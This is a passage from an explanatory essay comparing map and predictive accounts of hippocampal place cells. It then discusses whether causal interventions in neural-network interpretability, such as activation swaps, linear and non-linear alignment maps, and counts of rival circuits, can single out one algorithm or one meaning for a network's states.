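Memory and prediction can be as hard to tell apart as space and prediction. Suppose a cell encodes past visits to its place, with earlier visits discounted. In the three-place example, a long random walk has the same probabilities forwards and backwards, so the middle cell again has the values 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67. If the animal always runs from left to right, the values become 0, 1 and 0.5 by the time it reaches the end, and the field stretches forwards instead of backwards.

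The backward stretch that Mehta and colleagues found in CA1 therefore favours prediction over this kind of memory. Other cells may instead encode where the animal has been. *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* (2026) reports such cells among the grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across a room and which researchers have long regarded as a system for measuring distance.

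The hippocampus may instead infer a structure the animal can't observe directly. Yu, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Do grid codes afford generalization and flexible decision-making?*, contrast this with the successor representation, which is learned only from transitions the animal has experienced and so has trouble with a shortcut it has never taken. An animal that has inferred the overall layout can work out the shortcut at once. The inferred structure could also be non-spatial, such as the order of steps in a task.

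Yu and colleagues also mention splitter cells, which fire at a location only if the animal arrived by a particular route. A pure map of location cannot explain them, because the location is the same each time. They make sense if they represent a hidden state of the task, such as "in the corridor, on the way back from the left arm". They could still be predictive, because different hidden states can lead to different futures. Yu and colleagues discuss one model that also produces splitter cells. It stores several successor maps and picks the one that best fits recent experience.

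Replay also suggests that the hippocampus uses more than a record of habits. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, Widloski and Foster found that rats' replay follows the layout of a maze and adapts when the layout changes. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* argues that a successor representation can't update efficiently enough to explain this. It proposes a model that stores open space and barriers separately, so that a new wall changes only the barrier information. In simulations, the model's replays did not cross the new walls.

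While an animal moves, its place cells also fire in brief sweeps that represent places ahead of it. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) reports that these sweeps point towards the goal, and suggests that they, rather than the routes the rat has taken, may shape later replay. If so, the cells represent places ahead of the animal, but in the direction of its goal rather than simply along its usual route.

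### Prediction built on a map

Neuroscientists have tested the two accounts mainly in situations where they imply different firing, but the results have not singled out either one. The backward stretch on a track counts against a purely spatial account of CA1, and the locked doors count against the strongest predictive account. Bennett and colleagues come closest to dividing the two roles by region, but they propose a hierarchy in which both regions predict. CA1 would make short-range predictions from signals about boundaries and other features of the surroundings, and the subiculum would make longer-range predictions from the place cells.

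*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) combines the accounts within the hippocampus. It models place cells that learn a predictive map from spatial signals, including those of grid cells and cells that respond to boundaries, and from non-spatial signals about things such as objects and rewards. In such a model, the match with space need not be a by-product of prediction, because the inputs already include spatial information.

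The formula ψ = Mφ makes a merged account attractive. If γ is 0, M is the identity matrix and ψ equals φ, so the cells encode only the present location. As γ increases, the same cells give more weight to future locations. Mapping and predicting then differ in degree, and a cell with a horizon of one second could reasonably count as doing either.

The rat's behaviour could still depend on which relations among the cells its brain uses to plan. If a rat has always run from left to right and food appears behind it, a plan based only on its habits would not lead it back. But the cells can fire in an order the rat has not travelled, as they do in backward replay after a journey. Researchers could test whether rats plan with such sequences by interrupting backward replay just after the food appears and seeing whether the rats take longer to turn round.

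## Can experiments on a network's internals single out one interpretation?

Researchers can set every neuron in an artificial network to a value of their choice and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Neuroscientists can interrupt a rat's replay, but they don have this degree of control. Interventions on artificial networks rule out many of the interpretations that fit a network's structure, but two papers from 2025 show that many others can pass the same tests.

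### Swapping internal states

Many of these tests rely on causal abstraction, a theory of what it takes for a network to run a particular algorithm. Its central idea is that a change inside the network should have the same effect as the corresponding change inside the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches.

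One algorithm for this task compares the first two objects and stores whether they match. Another stores the first object and makes all the comparisons later. Both always give the right answer, so we can't tell them apart by their answers. But we can also run each algorithm on the objects A A, B B and replace its stored value with the value it stores when run on A C, D D.

| What the algorithm stores | Value for A A, B B | Value from A C, D D | Answer for A A, B B after the swap |
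|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first two objects match | Match | No match | No |
| The first object | A | A | Yes |

If a network answers "no" after researchers swap the corresponding activations, it is behaving like the algorithm that stores the comparison. In general, let an algorithm compute a stored value v = f(x) from the input x, and then an output g(x, v). Swapping in the value from another input s changes the output for input b to

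g(b, f(s)).

The network runs the algorithm if, for every pair of inputs, swapping an intermediate value in the algorithm and swapping the corresponding part of the network's activations give the same output. The share of tested pairs for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy.

Researchers also have to specify which part of the activations corresponds to v. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which this is easy. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. These outputs are equal only when the objects match. Trained networks usually spread such information over many units, so researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activations h into new coordinates φ(h). They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result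 back with φ⁻¹. In a network trained on the pairs task, treating groups of units as the stored values did not work, but treating groups of coordinates that way worked after the activation space was rotated.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

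- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most networks of practical interest come close to meeting these conditions. The result holds because each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough φ can work like a lookup table. The swapped coordinates identify which two inputs the researchers combined, and φ⁻¹ can convert those coordinates into activations that produce the required output, so the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

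Sutter and colleagues also looked for such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as φ. On the pairs task, their most flexible maps reached a swap accuracy of over 80 per cent in small networks with random weights. They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but φ reached 100 per cent swap accuracy in untrained models of every size.

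The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer φ had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before that point, while the accuracy of a linear φ rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. When φ is very flexible, high swap accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network runs an algorithm.

But the flexible maps had low swap accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the sentences used to train φ. A map that captured a real step in the model's calculation should have worked for new names too. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect φ exists, not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such studies.

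### Linear maps can mislead too

One response is to allow only linear maps, much as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow only simple readouts. The theorem then no longer applies, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this restriction, because networks may store some information non-linearly. They recommend deciding case by case. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network runs an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They think we should choose those maps based on what we want from an explanation, especially help in predicting how the network will generalise.

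*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can create a false impression. A language model may have one direction in activation space that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes the next verb plural. English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender, but a linear φ can connect the two directions.

Let d be the position along the gender direction, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let s be the position along the verb direction, with a plural verb when s is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so s = −1 for each. Now choose the coordinates

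u = d and w = s − d,

so that converting back gives d = u and s = w + u. For "the man", u = −1 and w = 0. If we swap in u = 1 from "the woman" and leave w alone, s becomes 0 + 1 = 1 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but only because φ⁻¹ adds u to w.

The researchers found a map of this kind in Pythia 1B. It wouldn't mislead anyone, because the model doesn't normally write "are" after "the woman". They found a more misleading case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A plausible algorithm for this stores whether to carry a one, as in 27 + 64 = 91. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then change the answer to 81, and with a linear φ, such swaps often produced the predicted answer.

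But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that φ used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss, so this test alone is not conclusive. The researchers could also use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, and such changes have nothing to do with carrying. This makes it more likely that φ created the connection.

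In both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions lined up. Checking the angle is useful, but it won't reveal every false connection, because two causally unrelated directions need not be at right angles.

### Counting rival explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1".

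Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Finally, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that passed every swap test. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, including some for each.

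Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one successful placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

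These totals exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm located in different units as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare units might perform a step twice. A circuit that works alone shows only what part of the network could do, and the whole network may not rely on it. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed every swap test in the same network.

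Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network, just as physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian form of classical mechanics. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs further evidence.

### Which restrictions help?

Preferring the smallest circuit does not always single out one interpretation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with an example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce the network's normal behaviour, and A alone is as small a circuit as B alone.

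Researchers can single out one circuit by intervening on individual units. If they set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B outputs 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. Requiring an explanation to match these results is easy to justify because the explanation then covers more of what the network does. If researchers can't perform these interventions, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices.

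Other restrictions concern how researchers divide the activations into parts. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with blocks of coordinates that each correspond to one concept. They prove that researchers can re-code each block separately and rearrange the coordinates without disturbing any interpretation based on the blocks, as long as they track where each block goes. Any other re-coding disturbs at least one of these interpretations.

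For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are separate concepts, each with value 0 or 1. We can recode them as y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂, which equals x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of giving one coordinate a fixed value. The proof shows which differences between codes are harmless once we have chosen the blocks, but it doesn't show which blocks to choose.

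Some interpretations that seem to compete also differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, and by this definition the circuit itself is also an interpretation. A description of each unit and a description of the comparisons the units carry out can therefore both be right.

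Work on larger models suggests that the problem varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons can often produce the same answer when a model's confidence is low, but less often when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits, using only defensible options. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were more than different descriptions of the same calculation.

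*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state their assumptions. For example, researchers who swap activations often assume that they have found every causal pathway and that the swap does not activate a normally dormant one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests asking whether different methods find equivalent features, which is an easier question than whether any method finds the true ones. Agreement between methods would be weaker evidence if they all assumed linearity.

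### One algorithm, two domains

If further tests ruled out every algorithm but one, we would know how the network calculates its answers, but we might still not know what its states represent.

In the pairs task, for example, suppose everyone agrees that a network stores whether the last two objects match. If those objects are faces, we can say the stored state represents two faces having the same expression. But someone else could use the same numbers to encode musical notes and run an identical network on them. The same state would then represent two notes having the same pitch. Every swap would have the same effect in both networks, so we couldn't use swaps to determine whether the state is about faces or notes.

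Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content, then using the algorithm to work out the content of the states in between. The assumption is reasonable for a child looking at pictures of faces, but for a language model it is much of what is in dispute, because critics doubt that the token "Poland" stands for a country inside the model.

Causal fit also doesn't settle whether a state misrepresents its input. Suppose the network treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We could say that it runs the comparison algorithm and has misrepresented those faces, or that it correctly runs a slightly different algorithm with an exception for that pair. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the first if it is simpler and predicts more, or if the larger system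 treats the response as an error and tends to correct it.

### Testing capitals against most mentioned cities

Experiments can do more to identify what a structure represents when the candidate interpretations differ in some cases. In an invented dataset of ten countries, six have a capital that is also the city texts mention most often with the country's name. In the other four, the capital and the most-mentioned city differ, as Canberra and Sydney probably do for Australia, and Abuja and Lagos for Nigeria.

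Suppose that, at some layer of a language model, each country's activation lies closest to that of one city. For the six countries whose capital is also their most mentioned city, it is that city. For the other four, it is the capital in two cases and the most mentioned city in two. The activations therefore match the capitals for eight of the ten countries and the most mentioned cities for eight, so structural fit favours neither interpretation.

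Researchers could carry out the test that Williams proposes by moving two countries' activations towards their capitals, or the other two countries' activations towards their most mentioned cities, and seeing which edit makes the model more successful. Suppose the model gives the actual next word an average probability of 0.5 in texts about countries for which the match it uses holds, and 0.1 in texts about the others. If there is the same amount of text about each country, the averages would be as follows.

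| Edit | Countries that match the capital | Countries that match the most mentioned city | Average probability if the model uses capitals | Average probability if it uses most mentioned cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Towards capitals | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Towards most mentioned cities | 6 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Researchers should also move the same activations equally far towards unrelated cities, in case any large change has a similar effect. And they should remove the directions used for the edits and check that the model's ordinary performance falls. If it doesn't, the edits might work through a connection that the model does not normally use, as in the addition example.

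The probability of the actual next word is the right measure for a model that has only learned to predict text. The test passages should cover the various ways people write about these countries, because passages that only name capitals would make the edit towards capitals look better than it is.

For a model trained further on human ratings, Williams would count true answers instead. The two measures could support opposite conclusions. Suppose the edit towards capitals raised the number of true answers from eight to ten but lowered the average probability of the next word from 0.42 to 0.34. This would be evidence that a model trained on ratings exploits the match with capitals, but evidence against that for a model trained only to predict text.

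Researchers can also check an interpretation with new tasks. Suppose they move Nigeria's activation from Lagos towards Abuja. If the model uses that activation to represent the capital, its answer about where foreign ambassadors work should also change, but its answer about the country's main port should not. Researchers could also train the model on a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did with Othello. Whatever the task, they should choose the edits using some countries and test them on others, because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed only when the names were new.

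A result that favors capitals would rule out only the rival interpretation that the researchers tested. The activations might instead match the city that most texts call the capital, which could be the actual capital in all ten cases. To separate these two interpretations, researchers would need a case where the two cities differ, like the imagined move of Poland's capital to Kraków.

Williams's test is impossible if the candidates match each other perfectly. If every country's capital were also its most mentioned city, no edit could improve one match without improving the other equally. Likewise, no edit could show whether a network's ten outputs stand for numerals or for letters with the same shapes.
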